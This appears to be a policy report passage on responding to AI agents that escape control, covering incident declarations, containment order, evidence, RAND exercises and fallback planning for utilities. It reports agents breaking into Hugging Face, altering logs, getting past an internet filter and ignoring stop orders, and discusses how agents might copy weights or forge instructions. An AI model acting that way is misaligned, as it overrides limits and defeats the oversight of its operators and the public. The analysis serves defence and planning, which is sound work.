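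A separate declaration is useful when nobody knows whom to give orders to. On 16 July the authorities could have learned from Hugging Face that autonomous agents had broken into its systems, but not which developer to address. An official would have needed no new legal power to declare an incident and ask every company testing agents to compare its records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask about its own data. A direct request to check its tests might have saved some of the three days that followed.

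The break-in was over and OpenAI was shutting down its tests by the time officials could have known whom to give orders to. An open declaration would still have given someone outside the company a reason to check that the shutdown was complete. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that all work with the affected family of models had stopped, but it later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

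Declaring too early could damage an innocent company or cause customers to disconnect systems they need. A declaration should therefore state what officials do and do not know, identify the system as narrowly as the evidence allows, and lapse unless someone renews it.

In the example case, the developer might have no duty to report that its agent had ignored an instruction, because nobody is hurt and disobedience is not necessarily deception. The electricity company might have to report within an hour. American grid reliability standards set that deadline for certain compromises of control systems at larger facilities, and they cover suspicious events as well as malicious acts. Officials might therefore hear first from the electricity company, which knows least about the cause. They would see only a local scheduling problem unless the office that received the company's report also heard from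 the developer and the cloud operator.

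## How incident-response plans would have to change

An incident-response plan sets out who detects a problem, decides what to do, contains it, restores service and informs others. In the example case, the developer, the cloud operator and the electricity company would probably each have one, but most plans deal with hackers. When an AI agent is the source of the problem, responders cannot safely assume, as those plans do, that disconnecting an infected machine will contain it or that they can trust their own email and software.

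### The plans now in force

Many American organisations base their plans on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition of this guidance described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. In 2012 organisations usually recovered within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition recommends sharing lessons during the response instead of waiting until it ends.

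Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides incident response among federal agencies. Each part of the response becomes harder when the source of the incident is an AI agent.

| Work | Who leads | Difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and disrupting whoever is responsible | Justice Department, through the FBI | There may be no offender |
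| Giving victims technical help | CISA | The developer needs help too, and some victims may not know they are victims |
| Gathering and sharing intelligence | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Most of the evidence is in the developer's records |
| Managing the effects on the affected organisation | The organisation itself | The developer may be both a victim and the source |

In a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The group coordinates their work, but each agency keeps its own powers and staff, and the group gains no authority over private companies.

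The National Cyber Incident Response Plan applies this division of roles in more detail. The version in force appears to be the original from 2016. CISA marked its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) as a draft that was not the government's final position. Public comment closed in February 2025, and a Greek newspaper, Oikonomikos Tachydromos, still described the update as a draft on 28 November 2026.

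The draft applies to incidents at Level 2 or above on a scale from 0 to 5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. Level 2 covers incidents that may affect public safety, national security or the economy, so the example case would probably qualify because of the electricity company. But the federal government would normally leave a private company to manage its own response, which makes much less sense when the company's system is endangering others than when the company is only a victim.

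### Federal guidance on agents

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. In its report on the workshop, NIST warns that response cycles built for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" (quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). NIST plans to update its main guidance and may split it into two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

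On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. They also define a near-miss, which would let a developer learn from an agent that almost escaped.

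"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If an intruder's hidden instruction caused the behaviour, the agencies would not treat it as primarily a control incident. This distinction helps investigators afterwards, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a plan at the start of an incident, when nobody knows the cause. Two separate NIST documents could create the same problem. Responders need one plan that starts when an agent is outside its limits and has not stopped, whatever the cause.

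A company can already bring more AI misbehaviour under its existing incident-response plan by setting out in its policies what each agent may do. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident that Nelson and colleagues use covers violations of an organisation's security or acceptable-use policies, as well as unauthorised threats to its computers. An agent that does unassigned work using only the permissions it was given may not look like an intrusion, but if that work violates company policy, it is clearly an incident and the plan applies.

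### Who may stop the agent

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may reserve decisions about critical services for themselves. Waiting for them could be too slow with an AI agent. It would be better to let the engineer on duty pause any agent that isn't supporting an essential service, and require a senior manager's approval to keep it running after a credible alarm. Under this rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would have needed that approval to let the hacking test continue in June 2026.

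For agents that support essential services, the engineer should have a list of milder steps that are safe to take immediately. Saul (2026), who runs the incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking the service, and the consequences of doing nothing. He also recommends listing in advance every account, key and access token an agent uses. Amazon sells cloud services, but this advice would be useful with any supplier.

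Contracts should settle what the companies may do to one another's systems. Nelson and colleagues say a contract with a service provider should define the provider's authority to act for the customer, such as by deactivating a service to contain an incident. As the customer, the electricity company also needs the right to disconnect the developer's agent without waiting for the developer to confirm that something is wrong.

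Somani and colleagues recommend preparation across the whole industry. They want developers to write escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. They want governments to track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who disclose risks. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but say these may not be enough. These priorities are sound, but a usable plan also needs a named decision-maker and an order of steps.

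No one in the federal government clearly has that job. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The Force's role in an emergency is unclear because Directive 41 and the draft national plan were written before it existed. The President cannot give it powers over private companies that the law does not already provide. Clayton's existing office would lead on intelligence with or without the Force. The Force could be a single point of contact for developers, but responders would need to know that before an emergency.

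### How fast to act

Participants in NIST's workshop warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can react. To contain an accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, such as automatic market halts and a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown. For a system that works against its operators, he proposes escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

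He also divides incidents into three classes according to how much disruption they justify:

| Class | System working against its operators | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: up to a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI tools that counter the agent | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval at set points |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Shutting down networks or denying computing power, with international help | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing up national networks |
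| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns coordinated across countries |

The classes discourage officials from starting with an extreme measure. Gruetzemacher would let only the highest political authority use Class 2, and only when officials are extremely confident about the threat. But the example case does not fit a single class. The damage so far is small enough for Class 0, while dealing with the copy abroad would require international help, which belongs to Class 1. Officials also would not know whether the agent was working against them. A practical plan could start with automatic, reversible steps in every case and escalate if the agent got around them.

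Gruetzemacher wants each circuit breaker to disconnect the AI system if the breaker itself fails. That is a good default for an agent doing office work. At an electricity company, disconnecting the system could cause the harm that responders want to prevent, unless a fallback starts at the same moment.

### What to cut first

A conventional plan often starts by isolating the infected computer. That may not contain an agent that uses many tools and services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the workshop. Responders would also have to withdraw its credentials and permissions. The following order puts the steps that are hardest to make up for later first:

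1. Block new copies. Engineers stop large outgoing transfers and prevent the agent from starting programs on other machines. The developer may never be able to recall a copy that leaves its network.
2. Revoke credentials, starting with any that can create new accounts or move money.
3. Cancel pending tasks, schedules and sub-agents.
4. Save the contents of the machine's memory, then end the agent's program.
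5. Shut down the model's servers once essential services no longer need them.

The engineers should prepare the first three steps together and carry them out within seconds of each other if they can, because an agent that notices the loss of one account might use another to create a replacement. If they see the agent copying its weights, they should skip the fourth step and end the program at once, even if that means losing evidence, because waiting could lose them the only chance to contain it.

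Responders who do not understand an incident may be tempted to stop everything because that is simpler. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that existing frameworks do not deal adequately with AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. As a result, an organisation may fail to grasp how far an incident extends and suspend far more than necessary. Good records of where each agent runs would make a narrower stop possible.

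### What evidence to keep

After an ordinary intrusion, investigators can often run the malicious program again and watch what it does. An AI model may respond differently to the same input, so repeating the agent's task may not reproduce the failure. Responders therefore need to save the exact version of the model, its settings and instructions, everything it read, and every request it made to a tool. Normal security logs omit much of this. The workshop's participants also wanted developers to record more of a system's reasoning.

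An agent's written reasoning helps but may not show why it acted, and the agent may have altered any record it could reach, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The developer should continuously copy records to storage that the agent cannot change, preferably at another organisation. Saving the contents of memory takes longer and works only while the machine has power, so staff need to know beforehand how to do it.

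### Whom and what responders can trust

An agent with access to a company's email could read the plan for stopping it and forge instructions. Responders should move to phones and accounts the agent has never had access to, and confirm important decisions by voice or in person. Priority calling services help calls get through crowded networks, but they don't prevent eavesdropping.

CISA's new strategy includes improvements for the government, such as investment in encrypted, resilient infrastructure to protect emergency communications, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026). CISA has given itself 180 days from October 2026 to submit an implementation plan, so companies need their own arrangements in the meantime.

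Responders will also want AI tools, because people cannot read tens of thousands of records in an hour. A tool based on the same model as the agent would be a bad choice because it might have the same fault, fail to recognise the behaviour as wrong, or help the agent. A model from another developer reduces this risk but does not remove it, since developers train their models in similar ways and a hidden instruction in the records could affect either model. It is safer to run a different model on an isolated machine with no credentials, and have people check its important findings against the original records.

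Letting an AI tool hunt the agent, as Vermeer suggested, is riskier. Gruetzemacher thinks such a tool would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. He would use it mainly to remove the remaining danger after containment, because shutting down computers and networks works faster.

### What proves that the stop worked

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If responders reconnect everything after containment alone, the system can operate freely again. Responders can also miss a running version even when nobody has hidden it, as OpenAI did in July.

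A silent agent may be dead, waiting or running elsewhere. Responders can get better evidence from several independent signs:

- The developer's logs show no requests to the model from the agent's accounts.
- The cloud operator sees the machines' computing load and power use fall as expected.
- Outside services confirm that they have cancelled the agent's tasks.
- Nobody tries to use the revoked credentials, which staff can keep under watch as a tripwire.

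None of these signs would reveal a dormant copy on a disconnected machine, so responders can be much surer that a known server has no copy on it than that no copy exists anywhere.

Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the federal practices of October 2026 also tell developers to confirm containment before agents resume, and to resume only when the developer's leaders are satisfied. Requiring the leaders' approval is stricter than leaving the decision to a team that wants to resume its experiment. But the leaders also want the product back in use, so an outside tester should examine the evidence before they decide.

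### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

No government has had to respond to a large loss of control, so planners rely partly on exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior officials who advise the President on national security.

In the first of the scenario's two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

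The four groups had 50 places in total. Current or former government officials filled 17, including seven who had been senior decision-makers, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One group of 11 was all officials, while another of 12 had only one.

Participants' decisions in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

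In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted to shut down selected machines and infrastructure, but participants thought the government had little ability to do so, and they did not know which systems to disconnect first. They asked for faster analysis of AI systems, backups for critical services, a private channel to China, and a detailed plan written in advance. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed for the response.

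These findings are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. The organisers designed the exercises to identify missing capabilities, so participants were likely to find many. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between sessions and chose a very severe event, in which the agents had already spread worldwide. Participants risked nothing by recommending a shutdown, whereas real officials would have to answer for the consequences. Still, the Hugging Face attack has since given some support to the emphasis on finding the source, because the victim could not at first tell whose agents were responsible.

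A more useful exercise for emergency planners would start earlier, when a single agent is disobeying instructions and has done little damage. It would include the developer's engineers and a power company's control room staff, and test whether they could reach each other and stop the agent. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants receive some of the missing capabilities or criticise ready-made plans.

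### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Developers have so far stopped AI systems more often than governments have. In September 2026 OpenAI, which had already stopped one training run, announced that it was also pausing other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as running them with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in that training run got past a filter on internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

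The pause went further than OpenAI's response in June, when staff let a suspicious test continue. It also covered tool use, which lets an agent affect other people's computers. The company could act quickly because it controlled the models and did not need a finding of fault.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had further safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Giving up a product suggests that the company took the problem seriously. But OpenAI chose the scope of the pause and the conditions for ending it, and no law required it to keep to either. A plan that depends on voluntary pauses also needs a way to deal with a developer that decides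 to carry on.

### The first three days of the example case

The following hypothetical timeline assumes that the developer cooperates, that nobody yet knows why the agent ignored its instruction, and that the electricity company can schedule its plants by hand.

| Time | Step | Who decides | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00 | The instruction to stop fails. The developer blocks new copies, revokes the agent's credentials, except any that power scheduling needs, and cancels its other tasks | Engineer on duty | The developer owns the machines at (a) and controls the accounts |
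| 9:20 | The developer telephones the cloud operator, the electricity company, CISA and the FBI | Developer's incident manager | Voluntary; state law may not require a report |
| 9:30 | The electricity company stops sending the agent's schedules to plants automatically, and checks those it has already sent | Control-room supervisor | The company runs its own system; the regional reliability coordinator can also give it binding instructions |
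| 10:00 | The cloud operator saves the memory of the machines at (b) and disconnects them | Developer, as the customer | The developer's consent under its contract |
| By 10:30 | The electricity company reports the event | The company's compliance staff | Grid reliability standards, if they cover this event and facility |
| 11:00 | Staff are scheduling the plants by hand, so the developer shuts down the servers at (a) | Developer's chief executive or a named deputy | The developer's ownership, though other customers may claim damages |
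| Noon | CISA asks other developers and cloud operators to look for copies | CISA's director | Voluntary cooperation |
| 1:00 pm | Federal agencies disconnect the agent | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Emergency directive, if the agent seriously threatens civilian agencies' information security |
| 2:00 pm | The developer asks the host at (d) to suspend the machine | The foreign host | Its contract with its customer and local law |
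| 5:00 pm | Other power plants run if manual scheduling leaves a shortage | Secretary of Energy | Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act |
| Day 2 | CISA coordinates a wider response and can draw on extra money | Secretary of Homeland Security | Declaration of a significant incident, if the likely harm is serious enough |
| Day 3 | The developer considers a limited restart | Developer's leaders, with outside testers | No law sets the conditions |

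The riskiest choice is to keep the developer's servers running from 9:00 to 11:00 so that the electricity company has time to prepare. If the engineers see the agent copying itself during those two hours, the developer should shut the servers down immediately and warn the control room by telephone. The electricity company might then have to run its plants on the last safe schedule until staff can replace it.

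Most of the early steps rely on ownership and contracts. If the developer refused to act, the electricity company could still disconnect the agent, and the cloud operator might be able to suspend the machines at (b) under its terms of service. The servers at (a) would be much harder to stop. Officials would need a restraining order or a presidential order. They might lack a legal claim for a restraining order while the agent has harmed nobody, and the legality of a presidential order would be doubtful.

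If there were evidence of an intruder, the FBI could also seek a search warrant, and the government could declare a grid security emergency if the agent imminently threatened the grid. Both steps would be much harder to justify if the engineers traced the agent's behaviour to its training.

At (d), the host might suspend the machine the same afternoon. If it refused, formally asking the host's government to seize the machine would take longer. By the third day, the developer could have good evidence that the agent had stopped at (a), (b) and (c) while the copy abroad was still running, so any restart should leave the electricity company disconnected.

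## Keeping essential services running during a shutdown

Stopping an AI agent leaves its work undone. In the example case, the electricity company needs a schedule for its power plants every day, whether or not the agent is running. The arrangements that keep essential work going when normal systems fail are called continuity of operations. American government agencies already plan for this, and their rules are a good starting point, but several of those rules don't work when the failed system is an AI model used in many places at once.

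### What federal agencies already plan for

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes continuity rules for the executive branch under a 2016 presidential directive. FEMA's *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2024) sorts what an agency needs into staff, equipment, information and sites. Most of the detailed requirements are in FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), which bind federal agencies but not private companies. FEMA (2024) publishes a guidance circular based on the same approach for companies, states and local governments.

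An agency begins by identifying its essential functions, the work it cannot put off even in an emergency, and makes a senior official accountable for each one. It then has to prepare the following:

- An order of succession lists at least three positions whose holders would take over, in turn, if a leader were unavailable.
- Written delegations of authority give those successors the legal power to act, with its limits and the conditions that start and end it.
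- An alternate site must be ready within 12 hours of activation and able to support essential functions for at least 30 days. A "hot" site runs around the clock and can take over immediately.
- Under an option called devolution, staff in another region take over both the work and the authority to do it, with almost no interruption.
- A communications plan ranks four methods in the order staff should try them, for example the office network, mobile phones, satellite phones and radio.
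- A restoration plan returns work to normal in order of priority, under a manager appointed for the purpose.

The agency head normally decides when to activate the plan. If no leader is available, staff act once preset conditions occur.

### Where these plans break down

FEMA tells agencies to choose alternate sites that the same incident is unlikely to affect, with separate power and telecommunications where possible. It also requires those sites to provide the systems and configurations that staff use every day. This is sensible after a fire, because people work faster with familiar tools. But if an everyday system depends on a model that its developer has shut down, the model will be unavailable at both sites. If the fault lies in the agent's program or instructions, a hot site could start a fresh copy of the agent minutes after engineers had stopped the original.

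Keeping several copies of important records protects an agency against losing them, but an AI agent with permission to edit records can change the original, and automatic copying then spreads the change to the backups. The agency needs an older copy that the agent could never reach, and a way to work out when the changes began. It also needs to check backups of software settings, because they may contain the agent's schedules and credentials.

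Succession rules cover leaders who have died or cannot be reached. After an AI shutdown, the leaders will probably be available, but it may be unclear who should make the decisions the agent had been making. If the electricity company lets its agent approve small schedule changes, a written delegation should name the position that takes over that power when the agent stops.

Shutting down an AI system can also cause an outage. Unlike a flood, a shutdown happens when someone decides to start it, and that person may be able to give a few hours' warning. The continuity plan should therefore start when a shutdown becomes likely. FEMA's examples of events that may activate a plan include actual or expected cyber incidents and computer outages. An agency could add a warning from its AI supplier to that list.

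### What users lost in June 2026

Users had no warning or transition period when Anthropic's two models were withdrawn in June 2026, Elly Rostoum writes in a commentary for the think tank CEPA. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to comply.

Rostoum argues that the order mainly hurt the people who defend computer systems. Every day, defenders look for flaws, fix them and test the repairs, and the disputed jailbreak was close to that routine. Anthropic showed the research paper behind the dispute to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". Attackers could still turn to Chinese models that American export controls do not cover.

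This account of who lost most is plausible, but it comes from an opinion piece that gives no figures for delayed repairs or successful attacks. Anthropic also chose the expert. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Some defenders may have had more to lose. Perez notes that the programme supplying them with Anthropic's restricted models had begun in early April with about fifty partner organisations. The clearest individual case is still Legion LegalTech, which sued after its Canadian developers lost access.

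An older model from the same developer was a reasonable substitute in June, when the concern was misuse of two particular products, but it would be a poor one if the developer suspected a fault in its whole model family, as OpenAI did in July. Rostoum also warns allied governments that the US government can cut off American AI services at any time, immediately and worldwide. A foreign hospital that uses such a service therefore cannot count on advance notice.

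### An inventory of what depends on AI

An organisation can prepare fallbacks only for the dependencies it knows about. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024) already requires agencies to map the people, systems, information and sites behind each essential function, and to look for places where one failure would stop the work. The map must also account for services from outside partners. Adding AI to the map would be a modest change.

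The difficult part is finding AI inside other companies' products. An organisation knows which agents it has bought, but it may not know that a supplier's forecasting program uses the same model. The inventory therefore has to cover suppliers, and contracts should require them to give notice before changing models. The hypothetical entries below show what the electricity company might find.

| Function | Where AI comes in | Tolerable outage | Fallback | Weakness |
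|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling power plants | The developer's agent | 2 hours | Staff with ordinary software | Only two employees know how |
| Forecasting demand | A supplier's program that uses the same model | 1 day | Last week's demand, adjusted for the weather | The supplier had not disclosed the model |
| Taking reports of power cuts | A chatbot on another developer's model | 4 hours | Telephone staff | Too few people during a storm |
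| Paying for fuel | The bank's payment checks | 3 days | Manual review at the bank | The company cannot test it |

Without the inventory, staff scheduling by hand might turn to the demand forecast and find that it had stopped too. The inventory would also be useful to an attacker or to the agent itself, so the company should keep it on paper or on a machine that no agent can reach.

### Fallbacks that do not share the fault

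The obvious fallback is a model from another developer. It should run on a different company's cloud, because a shutdown at a shared cloud operator could stop both models. But if a large developer shut down its models, thousands of customers might turn to the same competitor at once, and it might not have enough computers for them all. FEMA warns of a similar problem when several agencies share one emergency site. For services that people cannot go without for long, at least one fallback should use no AI.

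Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services running during a shutdown. He borrows from climate law, which prepares for harm that prevention has failed to avoid. Some attempts to stop an AI system will fail or come too late, so the law should also limit the damage that follows. Each organisation would have to maintain a defined minimum service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing, but would not have to restore normal service. Each sector would have its own rules for setting the minimum.

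Perez examined the main American continuity rules for health care, electricity and banking and found none that requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a high-risk system robust. Perez would also require the authority that orders a shutdown to be able to work without the systems it is stopping. An agency that used the developer's model to draft orders and sort incoming reports could disable itself in the first hour of the shutdown.

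Perez adds three narrower safeguards. Equipment that an agent controls should have a marked manual control that anyone present can use to stop it safely, without a password. For some actions, the law could require a delay before they become final, for example by holding a payment before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Institutions should also keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. The delays would be particularly useful in a shutdown because staff would have fewer actions to try to reverse afterwards, although Perez accepts that some decisions are too urgent to delay.

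A manual fallback depends on people who still know how to do the work. FEMA requires agencies to exercise their essential functions every one or two years, depending on the function. An agency could meet that requirement by moving its staff to another building, where they would use the same software. In a better drill, the electricity company would disconnect the agent and have staff schedule real plants for a shift. Early drills should take place on quiet days, with the agent ready to take over again, because a failed drill could disrupt the supply.

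The communications plan needs the same check. Office telephones may run over the same network as email, and the list of emergency numbers may be stored on a system that has gone down. FEMA requires a packet of contact details and instructions at every alternate site and allows it to be electronic, but for an AI shutdown it should be on paper.

### The European rules for banks

European financial firms already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and others. It requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts and to consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, they must also have an exit strategy, with a tested plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house.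 Contracts for these services must provide a transition period during which the old supplier continues the service.

DORA also lets a national supervisor, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of a service from a supplier that the EU has designated as critical. The supervisor must give the firms time to carry out their exit plans. None of the American powers that could stop an AI system includes a similar duty towards the system's users.

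The Act would need two changes to work for a loss-of-control event. Its exit plans suit an orderly departure over weeks or months, with the old supplier's help, whereas a shutdown order could end the service the same day. DORA's separate business continuity rules cover sudden failures, and firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. But neither set of rules requires the replacement to use a different model. A bank could switch suppliers and find that both resold the same developer's product. The register could reveal this if it recorded the model behind each service.

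### How much notice the electricity company needs

Whether a fallback protects a service depends on three lengths of time. Let F be the number of hours the company needs to get its fallback working, L the hours of notice it receives before the agent stops, and T the hours it can safely manage without new schedules. If staff start work as soon as they receive notice, the gap in service lasts F − L hours. The service is protected when:

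F − L ≤ T

If F is 6, L is 1 and T is 2, the company goes without new schedules for five hours, three more than it can tolerate. The table compares this plan with some alternatives, using invented figures.

| Plan | F | L | Gap in hours | Result when T is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 6 | 1 | 5 | Fails by 3 hours |
| More notice | 6 | 4 | 2 | Works, with no margin |
| Faster fallback | 3 | 1 | 2 | Works, with no margin |
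| Faster fallback, no notice | 3 | 0 | 3 | Fails by 1 hour |
| Fallback ready within the tolerable outage | 2 | 0 | 2 | Works, with no margin |

More notice costs the company nothing, but it leaves the agent running for three more hours. If the agent had a 5 percent chance of copying itself to another machine in any given hour, it would have about a 14 percent chance of doing so over those three hours. That risk could be acceptable if the alternative was a blackout, but not if a copy could do much worse damage elsewhere.

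A partial stop may be a better choice during the incident. The developer would cut off all the agent's tools except those it needs for scheduling, and an employee would check every schedule before it went to a power plant. The company would get its extra three hours, and the agent could do much less during that time. However, the agent has already ignored one instruction, so the limits must not depend on its cooperation. The employee also has to be able to recognise a dangerous schedule.

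A faster fallback requires preparation. It might take two of the six hours to call in trained staff, one to fetch plant data from an offline copy, and three to write the first schedule. Keeping a trained scheduler on every shift and a recent copy of the data in the control room would remove the first three hours.

The company should aim for a fallback that is ready within T, so that it needs no notice of a shutdown. It does not control how much notice it gets, and might get none if the developer's engineers saw the agent copying itself. T changes during the day and is likely to be shorter before the evening peak, so the plan should use the shortest value. F should be measured in unannounced drills, since managers may underestimate how long their staff will take.

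The federal 12-hour limit for alternate sites would be far too long for an AI shutdown. With one hour's notice, it would leave an 11-hour gap in service. FEMA recognises that some functions allow no downtime and recommends transferring them to staff at another site (devolution), but those staff would also need a way to work without the model.

### Reconnecting the agent

FEMA's restoration rules deal mainly with damaged offices. The standard status report covers staff, buildings and records, but not whether software is safe to use again. FEMA's recommendation that the restoration manager hold no other continuity role is still worth copying, because someone who has spent a week running the service by hand may be too eager to get the AI agent back.

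At the electricity company, that manager could require the following steps after the developer has shown that it has dealt with the fault:

1. Staff compare the company's records with the offline copy and enter the work they did by hand. Otherwise the agent would plan from data that was days out of date.
2. The company issues new credentials that cover scheduling and nothing else.
3. The agent writes schedules that nobody uses, and staff compare them with their own. The trial should include difficult cases, such as the sudden loss of a power plant.
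4. Staff order the agent to stop during the trial, confirm that it has, and time their own switch to manual work.
5. The company lets the agent schedule a few plants, with people still on shift who can take over.

These tests would show that the agent can do its job and that the company can manage without it, but they cannot prove that the original behaviour will not return, especially if nobody found the cause. Gruetzemacher points out that replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that no contained system remained on them, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do this on a large scale unless the damage has been close to existential. A single company could more easily replace a few control-room servers. It could also decide not to reconnect the agent, since the federal rules allow an organisation to adopt a new way of working instead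 of returning to the old one.

### Whether duplicate systems cost too much

Companies adopt AI agents partly to save money, and a second system with trained staff could use up much of the saving. This objection applies most to a full duplicate, which few services need. A hospital might have to keep admitting and treating emergency patients without AI, but it could let routine billing wait for a week. The inventory shows which functions can tolerate only short outages, and the company can accept longer interruptions to the rest.

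A fallback also helps if the supplier goes bankrupt, has an ordinary computer failure or withdraws a product, as Anthropic had to in June. Suppose a manual fallback costs $2 million a year and would prevent a loss of $40 million. It pays for itself if the chance of such an interruption, from any cause, is above 5 percent a year. A company may still decide against it because much of the loss from a blackout falls on customers. That is a good reason for a legal duty like the one Perez proposes, and for letting regulated utilities recover reasonable costs through their prices.

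Fallbacks also make a shutdown easier to order, because, as Gruetzemacher argues, leaders are more likely to authorise one if they know the harm will be manageable. If fallbacks reduced the cost of the hypothetical $200 million shutdown to $50 million, the chance of disaster needed to justify it would fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and officials could act on much weaker evidence.

Company fallbacks would not be enough if officials had to shut down networks or power across a region. Gruetzemacher would prioritize food, medicine and electricity when preparing for such a shutdown, and notes that the public cannot tell whether federal plans could handle a nationwide loss of infrastructure. Preparing on that scale would cost far more, and the case for doing so depends on how likely one thinks such a shutdown is.

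Some small utilities and hospitals could not afford even a minimal fallback on their own. They could share trained staff with their neighbours, unless they all used the same model and would need those staff on the same day. If they cannot share staff, they would do better to keep employees running any service that people cannot safely go without, and use the agent only for advice.
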